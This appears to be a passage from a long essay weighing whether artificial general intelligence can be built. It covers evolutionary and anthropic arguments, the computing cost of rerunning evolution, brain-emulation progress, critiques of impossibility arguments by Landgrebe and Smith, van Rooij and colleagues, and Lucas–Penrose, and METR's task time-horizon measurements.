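1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
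2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom regard premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4, so the argument depends on premises 2 and 3. Premise 3 requires an optimism about engineers that evolution can't justify. Someone that optimistic wouldn't need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution had failed to solve.

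Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives some evidence for optimism. It lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but came fairly easily to a modern civilisation. People can theorise and plan, whereas evolution works only by small changes to what already exists. Shulman therefore treats evolution's record as an upper bound on how difficult a problem is for us. But evolution produced bacteria more than three billion years ago, and in 2000 no biologist could have made one from raw chemicals, despite knowing in great detail what a bacterium consists of. The upper bound holds only where engineers search at least as well as evolution does, and nobody can be sure in advance that intelligence is such a field.

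The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces premise 3 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun the relevant part of evolution, using programs that mutate and compete in place of animals. This version doesn't require any judgment about engineers. Both arguments still need premise 2, that human intelligence was not hard to evolve.

### What we can learn from having evolved

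Intelligence could be very hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom show why by comparing two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so intelligence arises on only 1 in $10^{1000}$ planets with life.

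In both scenarios, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to find none on Earth, so finding it is evidence that it isn't. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't give us the same evidence, because without it we wouldn't be here to look.

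The observable universe has very roughly $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ stars, so at odds of 1 in $10^{1000}$, intelligence would be unlikely to arise in it even once. The scenario therefore requires a universe enormously larger than the part we can see, perhaps an infinite one, a possibility cosmologists take seriously.

General intelligence is still possible in principle even if human brains are the product of a fluke that happens once in $10^{1000}$ planets, because those brains exist and are physical. The selection effect casts doubt only on the inference from "evolution did it" to "it can't be very difficult".

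How much it threatens that step depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, or a thousand people if it lands tails, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find that your room is one of the first ten. On heads, everyone would find this; on tails, only one person in a hundred would. Under Self-Sampling alone, the probability of heads is therefore

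$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Before looking at the room number, someone who also assumes Self-Indication thinks tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The room number then favours heads by a hundred to one, which cancels the initial preference for tails, so they end with a probability of one half.

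The two principles give very different results when applied to evolution. Under Self-Sampling, our existence doesn't favour either scenario, because all evolved intelligent beings find that they evolved, whichever one is true. Under Self-Indication, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of $10^{1000}$, because that scenario produces that many times as many planets with observers like us. Suppose all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard Intelligence. According to Shulman and Bostrom, someone who accepted Self-Indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

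Self-Indication has strange implications. It would let us infer a lot about biology merely from the fact that we exist. It would also require anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one. Many people find the principle hard to believe, and a case for AGI that depends on it is only as good as the principle itself, so we should see how far the evidence goes without it.

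Under Self-Sampling, the useful evidence comes from events that our own existence didn't require, such as the evolution of clever octopuses. Their last common ancestor with us lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. People could have evolved on a planet without octopuses or crows, so the selection effect can't explain why these animals are clever. Evolution seems able to get from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use without extraordinary luck.

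This evidence has two limits. First, all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the luck may have come earlier. The eyes of people, octopuses and flies are very different, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the first nervous systems might likewise have made intelligence possible in every clever animal. Second, no animal outside our own line has reached human-level intelligence. A crow's brain may be like a chess program, good at what it does but impossible to extend. Or other species might have got there in time if humans hadn't first wiped out their own closest relatives and become the dominant tool-users.

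The dates in Earth's history add something too. Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson developed a model in which intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would take longer, on average, than the whole time a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets where all $n$ steps succeed in time, the fraction that finish within the first fraction $f$ of the habitable period is $f^{\,n}$. Human intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, since the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. With seven hard steps,

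$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21$$

so about a fifth of successful planets would be as early as ours. With twenty steps the figure is about 1 per cent. Earth's history therefore fits a handful of hard steps much better than dozens. In this model the successful steps also tend to spread out over the available time, however difficult each one was, so it is unlikely that more than one fell in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Nor can intelligence have been very easy to evolve, or it would probably have appeared much sooner.

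The model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard any of them was. A single step with odds of 1 in $10^{1000}$ fits the dates. How much such a step matters to engineers depends on which one it was. An improbable first living cell makes no difference to them, because they already have computers, but it might matter a lot if the improbable step was an arrangement of neurons that could grow into a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence under Self-Sampling is mixed and gives premise 2 perhaps moderate support. That seems about right, and it is far weaker support than people usually infer from the sentence "evolution did it".

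### The cost of rerunning evolution

We can test the argument from evolutionary algorithms with arithmetic. To find out whether a brain design is any good, a program has to simulate the brain as it learns and acts, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about $10^5$, that would make $10^{24}$ neurons, and another factor of ten allows for every other animal. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To fit a billion years into one, the computer has to run $10^9$ times faster than life:

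$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} = 10^{34}$$

The machine must simulate this many seconds of neuron activity every second. The computing power it needs depends on how detailed each simulated neuron must be.

| Model of a neuron | Operations to simulate one neuron for one second | Operations per second to rerun evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ |
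| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | $10^{40}$ |
| Detailed neuron with many compartments | $10^{9}$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one should be $10^{34}$. Getting $10^{31}$ would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second. They may have divided by a thousand for the more abstract model but left out the thousand operations per second they were dividing. The error understates the computation needed in the least demanding case by a factor of a thousand, but it doesn't affect their conclusion, because the fastest computer of 2012 managed only $10^{16}$ operations per second.

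The fastest supercomputer on the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026) is LineShine in Shenzhen, at about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ floating-point operations per second. That is roughly 220 times the 2012 figure, but the corrected low figure of $10^{34}$ is still about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ times as high. If computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed, reaching even that low figure would take another 105 years.

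An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection doesn't specifically favour intelligence, and in dangerous places it may favour animals that mature quickly over those that learn well. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of selection acts on contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and a world for the animals to live in, which would add to the total. They doubted that the argument from evolutionary algorithms could succeed.

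Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has since made the estimate less relevant by taking another route. If each of the 100,000 chips behind a model like Astra did $10^{15}$ useful operations a second for a hundred days (the speed and duration are round assumptions), the training run would take about $10^{27}$ operations. A year at $10^{34}$ operations per second comes to about $3 \times 10^{41}$, about fourteen orders of magnitude more.

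Much of the saving comes from how the network learns. Evolution makes a random change, which is then tested by whether the animal leaves more offspring, a very rough measure that takes a lifetime. A training program calculates the right direction to adjust all of a network's billions of numbers together, using a few times the computation needed to run the network once.

The rest of the saving arises partly because a language model learns from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved and whose cultures had thousands of years to work things out. The model doesn't have to discover arithmetic or the idea of an argument. The success of such models therefore doesn't show that intelligence is easy to find from nothing, and it cannot settle the dispute about Hard Intelligence. Astra also does poorly at much ordinary office work, so the fourteen orders of magnitude are the saving only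 on the abilities it has, which may not be enough for AGI.

The estimate for evolution also doesn't show that AGI must be a century away, because it covers only what would be required by one very wasteful method that nobody plans to use.

### How far brain emulation has got

Copying a brain would need far less computing than rerunning evolution, but it needs knowledge that nobody has. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it more strictly than Chalmers does. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary never mentions. An emulation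 of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

By this standard, nobody has yet emulated any brain, not even a worm's. The table shows researchers' progress in emulating the brains of the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues cover.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the wiring | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, for about ten worms | some basic behaviours |
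| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | images of the whole brain, with checking under way | single circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | parts of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre of cortex, almost all unchecked | very large networks with guessed wiring |

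Critics cite the worm *C. elegans*, because scientists published its wiring in 1986 and still can't reproduce the animal. Schons replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* that modellers lack data. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but they also need recordings from a living animal to learn how strongly each connection acts. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, in worms that cannot move. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own diameter every second, and no program can keep track of the cells. Simulating the worm would take very little computing power, since one chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons. This is a good answer to anyone who says emulation is impossible, but it gives less reason to expect emulation soon, because forty years with a complete wiring map have not been enough to emulate 300 neurons.

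Emulating flies has gone better. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model from the fly's complete wiring map and fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was kept silent so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a software copy of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. The copy cannot form memories because its connections never change, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). An emulation would have to learn, since real flies do.

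For larger brains, computing power is well ahead of knowledge of the wiring. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of real speed. But they had to guess the wiring from a brain scan of one researcher, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

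A team at Jülich in Germany has since shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny's objection that even with simulations as large as a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". A more realistic model, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer and simulates the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections.

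Schons estimates that simulating a human brain in real time with simple model neurons would take about $10^{19}$ operations per second. LineShine can already perform about a fifth of that, although moving data between chips would slow it down badly. Measurement is much further behind. Researchers can record about a million neurons at 20 readings a second each, or 20 million readings a second in total. Recording a whole human brain at 200 readings a second per neuron would take about 17 trillion a second, almost a million times as many. This may never be possible in living human brains, in which case modellers would have to infer how neurons behave from the structure of dead tissue. Nobody yet knows how well that would work, or which details of the tissue matter.

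A review led by Ruohan Zhang at Warwick, covered in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, also argues that a copy of a particular person's brain can only be as accurate as the measurements behind it. When Stanford announced a plan in November 2026 to collect five years of data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) noted doubts about whether it was feasible or useful.

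Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or young zebrafish brain in three to eight years, given about $100 million. His optimistic estimate for a human brain is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he allows for ten times the cost and a further 20 to 50 years. Even the optimistic cost assumes that prices keep falling, since he estimates by simple extrapolation that a first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gives similar dates, but they add little independent support because the institute was describing the report that Schons led and one of its own scientists helped write.

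Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so if AGI is near, it will almost certainly come from another approach.

### From possible to buildable

The human brain weighs less than a kilogram and a half and runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't physically require a data centre. But these figures describe a finished design. We can't infer from them what resources people would need to find a design of their own, or how much power it would use.

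The brain's existence also doesn't show which method would produce AGI. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program by hand, and doubts only the last. Neural networks were named after and loosely inspired by biological ones, but their units, their connections and the way they change over time are unlike the brain's. Even if the brain's existence shows that AGI is possible, it gives no reason to expect AGI from current methods.

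The brain is not evidence of when AGI will be built, just as the Sun was not evidence of when fusion power would arrive. The brain was as good a proof of possibility in 1950 as it is now, so anyone who thinks AGI is near has to rely on something that has changed since then, such as the abilities of recent systems.

Premise 1 itself is a much weaker claim, and it is hard to reject for anyone who believes that the brain is a physical object. Landgrebe and Smith do believe that, so they have to dispute the inference that, because the brain is physical, a computer can run a model of it.

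## Arguments that AGI cannot be built

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith restated their argument that AGI cannot be built because of limits on what mathematics can describe.

1. A computer can only carry out algorithms, and every algorithm puts some mathematical model into practice.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a human being in natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
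4. So no computer program can reproduce the system's behaviour.

In a complex system, as this argument uses the term, the parts change their roles, and new parts join while others leave. Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down, and a tiny difference at the start can become a large one later. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book behind the argument, gives the weather and the stock market as examples.

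### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The formal support for premise 3 is the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, the average roll is about 3.5 whether you roll one die six thousand times or six thousand dice once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. In each round, the toss of a fair coin multiplies a player's whole wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Across many players, the average gain is 5 per cent a round:

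$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05$$

But a single player who keeps going will win about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. The typical change per round is therefore

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

or a loss of about 5 per cent. Suppose a great many people start with $100 each and play 100 rounds. Their average wealth at the end is about $13,000, because a few lucky players have made fortunes, but at least half of them have about 52 cents or less.

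Learning theory's guarantees of good performance hold only if a model's new data come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so nobody can take an adequate sample of human behaviour, and a model's success on past data does not guarantee success in new situations.

The gamble illustrates the definition well but does little to support this conclusion. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin's odds are the same in every round, so a program could learn them from past rounds and use them in later ones. It could also play well if the rules let players stake only part of their wealth. Staking a quarter each round is best in the long run. A win then multiplies wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, and the typical player gains about 0.6 per cent a round.

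Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are much less regular than the gamble. That is true, but it means that non-ergodicity alone isn't the obstacle. A learner would fail if the odds changed in ways it couldn't predict from past data. Some human affairs change like that, but many, such as grammar, arithmetic and the layout of most kitchens, stay much the same from year to year. We can't work out from the mathematics of ergodicity how often trained systems fail for this reason, so we have to measure it.

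### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, since an ordinary one cannot simulate quantum systems exactly. The principle gives a strict version of the existence argument: if it is true, and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer could simulate a brain.

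Landgrebe and Smith reply first that the principle is an unproved conjecture. Their main reply is that the principle assumes someone already has a full description of the system. They don't deny that a computer could then work out what the system will do, but they argue that nobody could know enough about a brain. The calculation would need the equation for all the brain's interactions, the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would only follow one path through a non-ergodic world and would be no better at forecasting that world.

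The last point is weak, since a human life is also one path through the world, and an AGI doesn't have to forecast better than a person. The main reply is much better, because nobody is going to measure the $10^{26}$ particles in a living brain.

Landgrebe and Smith write that simulation may be possible in principle, but that people cannot obtain the models it requires in practice. On that account, AGI remains possible in principle, as premise 1 of the case for preparing requires. They dispute the further claim that people could build it given enough time. If they are right, the case for preparing still fails, but at a later step.

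Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorems don't show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function at all. They are right about this, and defenders of AGI shouldn't rely on these theorems.

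### Whether AGI needs a model of the brain

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. The short version of the argument leaves out this premise, which Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist, objects to in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Rapaport answers that the goal is to do what people can do, by whatever method. People differ widely in ability, so an AGI needs only to fall anywhere within the human range.

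Simon makes a similar distinction with hurricanes. Nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular storm will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who wants a copy of their own mind to outlive them may need a model that accurately predicts that particular mind, but a builder of AGI needs only one that behaves as minds generally do.

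Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that perfection plays any part in their argument. They say nobody understands how even a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met, so nobody can imitate that ability at any level of exactness. This assumes that engineers have to understand an ability before they can produce it. People build steam engines without being able to analyse everything that happens inside one, as Rapaport observes, and developers build language models in the same way.

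His other main objection is to the word "impossible". Mathematicians have proved that certain programs cannot exist. The best-known proof concerns the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever finish. Suppose someone had one. They could use it to write a second program that, when given its own code as input, loops forever if the first predicts that it will stop, and stops if the first predicts that it will loop. The first program's prediction would then be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

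Rapaport finds no proof of this kind in Landgrebe and Smith's book. They show at most that no known kind of mathematics can model complex systems, and then conclude that no kind ever will. They cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought it impossible to develop new mathematics that could. The opinion of two great physicists is some evidence, but much weaker than a proof.

### Whether the argument would rule out people

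People live among the same complex systems as any machine would. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical system can cope with such surroundings, even though nobody gave it an adequate model of them.

Simon turns this into a dilemma. Individuals don't cope very well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and their best tools for hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If coping means performing as well as someone with an adequate model, people don't cope, and an AGI doesn't have to either. If rough, often mistaken approximations are enough, a computer can have those too.

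Computers can work by feedback as well as from models, so the argument can't be defended by saying that brains cope without any models whereas computers have nothing else. A thermostat keeps a room warm through unpredictable weather without a model of the weather, because it measures the temperature and adjusts the heating. A program that acts, checks the result and tries again has the same advantage. It carries out an algorithm, but the algorithm doesn't have to be a model of everything around it.

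Simon also considers a weaker claim that Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on, that only something as complex as a brain can be intelligent. He calls this unproven and adds that trained neural networks may be complex enough. Their parts change and take on different functions during training. They can also behave non-ergodically, getting stuck in one of many possible end states depending on where they started.

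In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that for mathematical reasons no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality. They gave three obstacles: dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, nobody could collect enough data, and speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid. They allowed that machines might manage conversation in "highly restricted contexts".

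Three years later, ChatGPT was talking to the public about almost anything. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no machine has mastered dialogue in full generality, and language models do handle some conversations badly. But the three obstacles should have stopped machines well before this point, and the 2019 paper gives no reason to think that they apply only to the conversations machines still can't handle.

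Their 2026 essay adds the prediction that machines will be unable to handle sequences of symbols that were not in their training material. AI systems have already produced new mathematical proofs, which are strong evidence against this prediction. The essay also criticises benchmarks, but admits that faulty tests would not show AGI to be impossible.

### A theorem about learning from people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, start from the opposite assumption about the mind. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in the mathematical sense. What they claim to have proved is that nobody can find it by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "flying pigs are also possible in principle".

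Their notion of difficulty comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. If a method takes $n^3$ steps on an input of length $n$, doubling the length multiplies the number of steps by eight. If it takes $2^n$ steps, doubling the length from 20 to 40 raises the number of steps from about a million to about a trillion. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, and intractable if no method does.

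The problem they study is called AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and the behaviour people show in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that acts as a person might more often than guessing would:

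$$P(A \text{ acts as a person might}) \;\ge\; \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

The program receives situations drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, each described in at most $n$ symbols. Of the $m$ possible behaviours, a person might show any of $h$ in a given situation. If $h$ is 10 and $m$ is 1,000, picking a behaviour at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat chance only by a small margin, $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as the descriptions get longer, though not too fast. Dr Ingenia also doesn't need to succeed on every attempt.

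van Rooij and colleagues prove that this is intractable by connecting it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a source of examples, each a string of symbols with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. (His result, like most in this field, depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.)

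The proof then supposes that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method and uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on the examples several times, which produces several programs.
3. Test each program on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

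The learning method should find a program that does better than chance if a perfect program exists, but it cannot find one if none exists. The procedure would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly. This is a contradiction, so the fast learning method cannot exist. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only looks like a human mind.

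### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the first step of that procedure. Perfect-vs-Chance allows almost any source of examples, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. A method that learned from human behaviour but failed on those other sources could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not create a contradiction. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn from every source, which is far more than an AGI developer needs.

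Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that something must be wrong with the proof. The proof doesn't depend on the data coming from people, so the same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to classify these photographs, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The reasoning would also apply to sorting pictures into bright and dark ones, which is trivially easy.

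The remaining theorem shows that some patterns are too hard for any fast method to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It does not establish whether human behaviour is one of those patterns. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, and a learning method with the right built-in assumptions can exploit it. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited natural images. Children, too, learn to behave like the people around them from a modest amount of experience, with a brain whose design evolution has supplied.

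Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow any algorithm with pencil and paper, including ciphers designed to defeat prediction. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody could learn to predict messages a person has encrypted with a secret key, but replies that this isn't a natural or interesting thing to ask. No human could do it either, so matching people can't require it.

The success of language models also counts against applying the theorem to human data. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail even their very low standard of doing slightly better than chance. But a chatbot's reply to a question is very often something a person might say, which a random string of letters almost never is. The systems may still behave unlike people in many situations, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that careful tests often reveal this, but their theorem predicts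 much worse performance.

Guerzhoy mentions one reply from van Rooij, who stressed on social media that the proof covers only distributions a computer could sample efficiently. This restriction excludes some distributions but still allows many that don't resemble any human behaviour. The journal that published the theorem also published Guerzhoy's criticism in 2026.

The same year, van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, in an article that relies on the theorem and doesn't discuss the objection. In Radboud University's announcement of the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. Much of the article is about whether psychologists should replace human participants with AI systems. They may have good reasons not to, even if the theorem has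 no bearing on AGI.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Nobody has proved that either.

### The Gödel argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that the human mind is not a machine that applies a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules. For any formal system $F$ strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence $G$ that in effect states "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". If $F$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove $G$, so $G$ is true. Lucas and Penrose add that a human mathematician can see that $G$ is true, and so can do something that $F$ cannot, whichever system $F$ is.

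The standard reply is that the mathematician has only shown that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and a machine running $F$ can prove the same conditional statement. Every version of the proof depends on such a condition, including the one in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). To get further than the machine, the mathematician would have to know that $F$ is consistent, and nobody could see this by inspecting a system as complicated as a human mind. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems, such as the axioms for arithmetic that Gottlob Frege spent years on before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

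In any case, an AGI doesn't have to be a system that never contradicts itself. It has to match people, who contradict themselves often.

### Ruling out AGI and ruling out one route

People often offer an argument that one route to AGI is impossible as if it showed that no method will ever produce AGI. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, keeps the two claims separate. Bui argues that neural networks of the current kind cannot become AGI at any scale because they lack the necessary structure, and then proposes principles for a machine that would have it.

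The table gives what each argument would rule out if it were sound.

| Argument | Would rule out | Would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | every machine that people could engineer | simulation of a brain by someone who somehow had a full description of it |
| van Rooij and colleagues | finding a human-like program by learning from examples of behaviour | methods that use other information, such as the wiring of a brain |
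| Lucas and Penrose | ordinary computers | on Penrose's version, devices that use whatever physical process the brain uses |
| Bui | current neural networks | networks or other machines with a different structure |

An argument against only one approach to building AGI can still be important. A proof that current neural networks cannot lead to AGI would make it very unlikely that AGI is near, even if AGI remained possible.

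Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. A task may be impossible for any computer, take any computer too long, or be doable by a computer but not learnable from a feasible amount of data. He finds that a surprising number of arguments that seem to depend on one of the first two limits actually depend on the third. More data or a better-designed learner can sometimes overcome a limit on learning, so these arguments give much less reason to conclude that AGI can never be built.

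### How much credence the arguments deserve

Given the usual assumption about hard problems, a person can be almost certain of van Rooij and colleagues' theorem and still have very little confidence in the claim about AGI, because the claim doesn't follow from the theorem. Similarly, Gödel's theorem is secure, but the conclusion about people drawn from it is doubtful.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is harder to dismiss completely. Nobody has shown that engineers can produce every human ability without a model of the system behind it, and some ability may stay out of reach. But they make a claim about all future methods and support it mostly with the failure of known ones, and machines have already done much of what they once said was impossible. A probability of a few per cent that they are right seems reasonable. Even someone who finds them more persuasive would need answers to Rapaport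 and Simon before putting it much above a half.

The invented figures used earlier for the case for preparing, which came to 0.0095, show how much this matters. Suppose someone reads Landgrebe and Smith, raises their credence that nobody can ever build AGI from 0.05 to 0.3, and leaves the other two figures at 0.1. The result becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.007$$

which is about a quarter lower and would rarely change what anyone should do. To reduce the original figure to a tenth, they would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that AGI is impossible.

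## What measurements say about the distance left

Nobody can work out from theory how likely AGI is to be near, so the best evidence is what AI systems can already do and how quickly that is changing.

### The length of task AI can finish

The most widely quoted measurement is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and scores the attempts automatically. Agents usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

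$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is $h$. When $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

An agent's 27-hour horizon is measured by how long people take to do the tasks. The agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people used for comparison are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average.

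In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR (2026) had found that the horizon doubled every 196 days, a little over six months, from 2019 to 2025.

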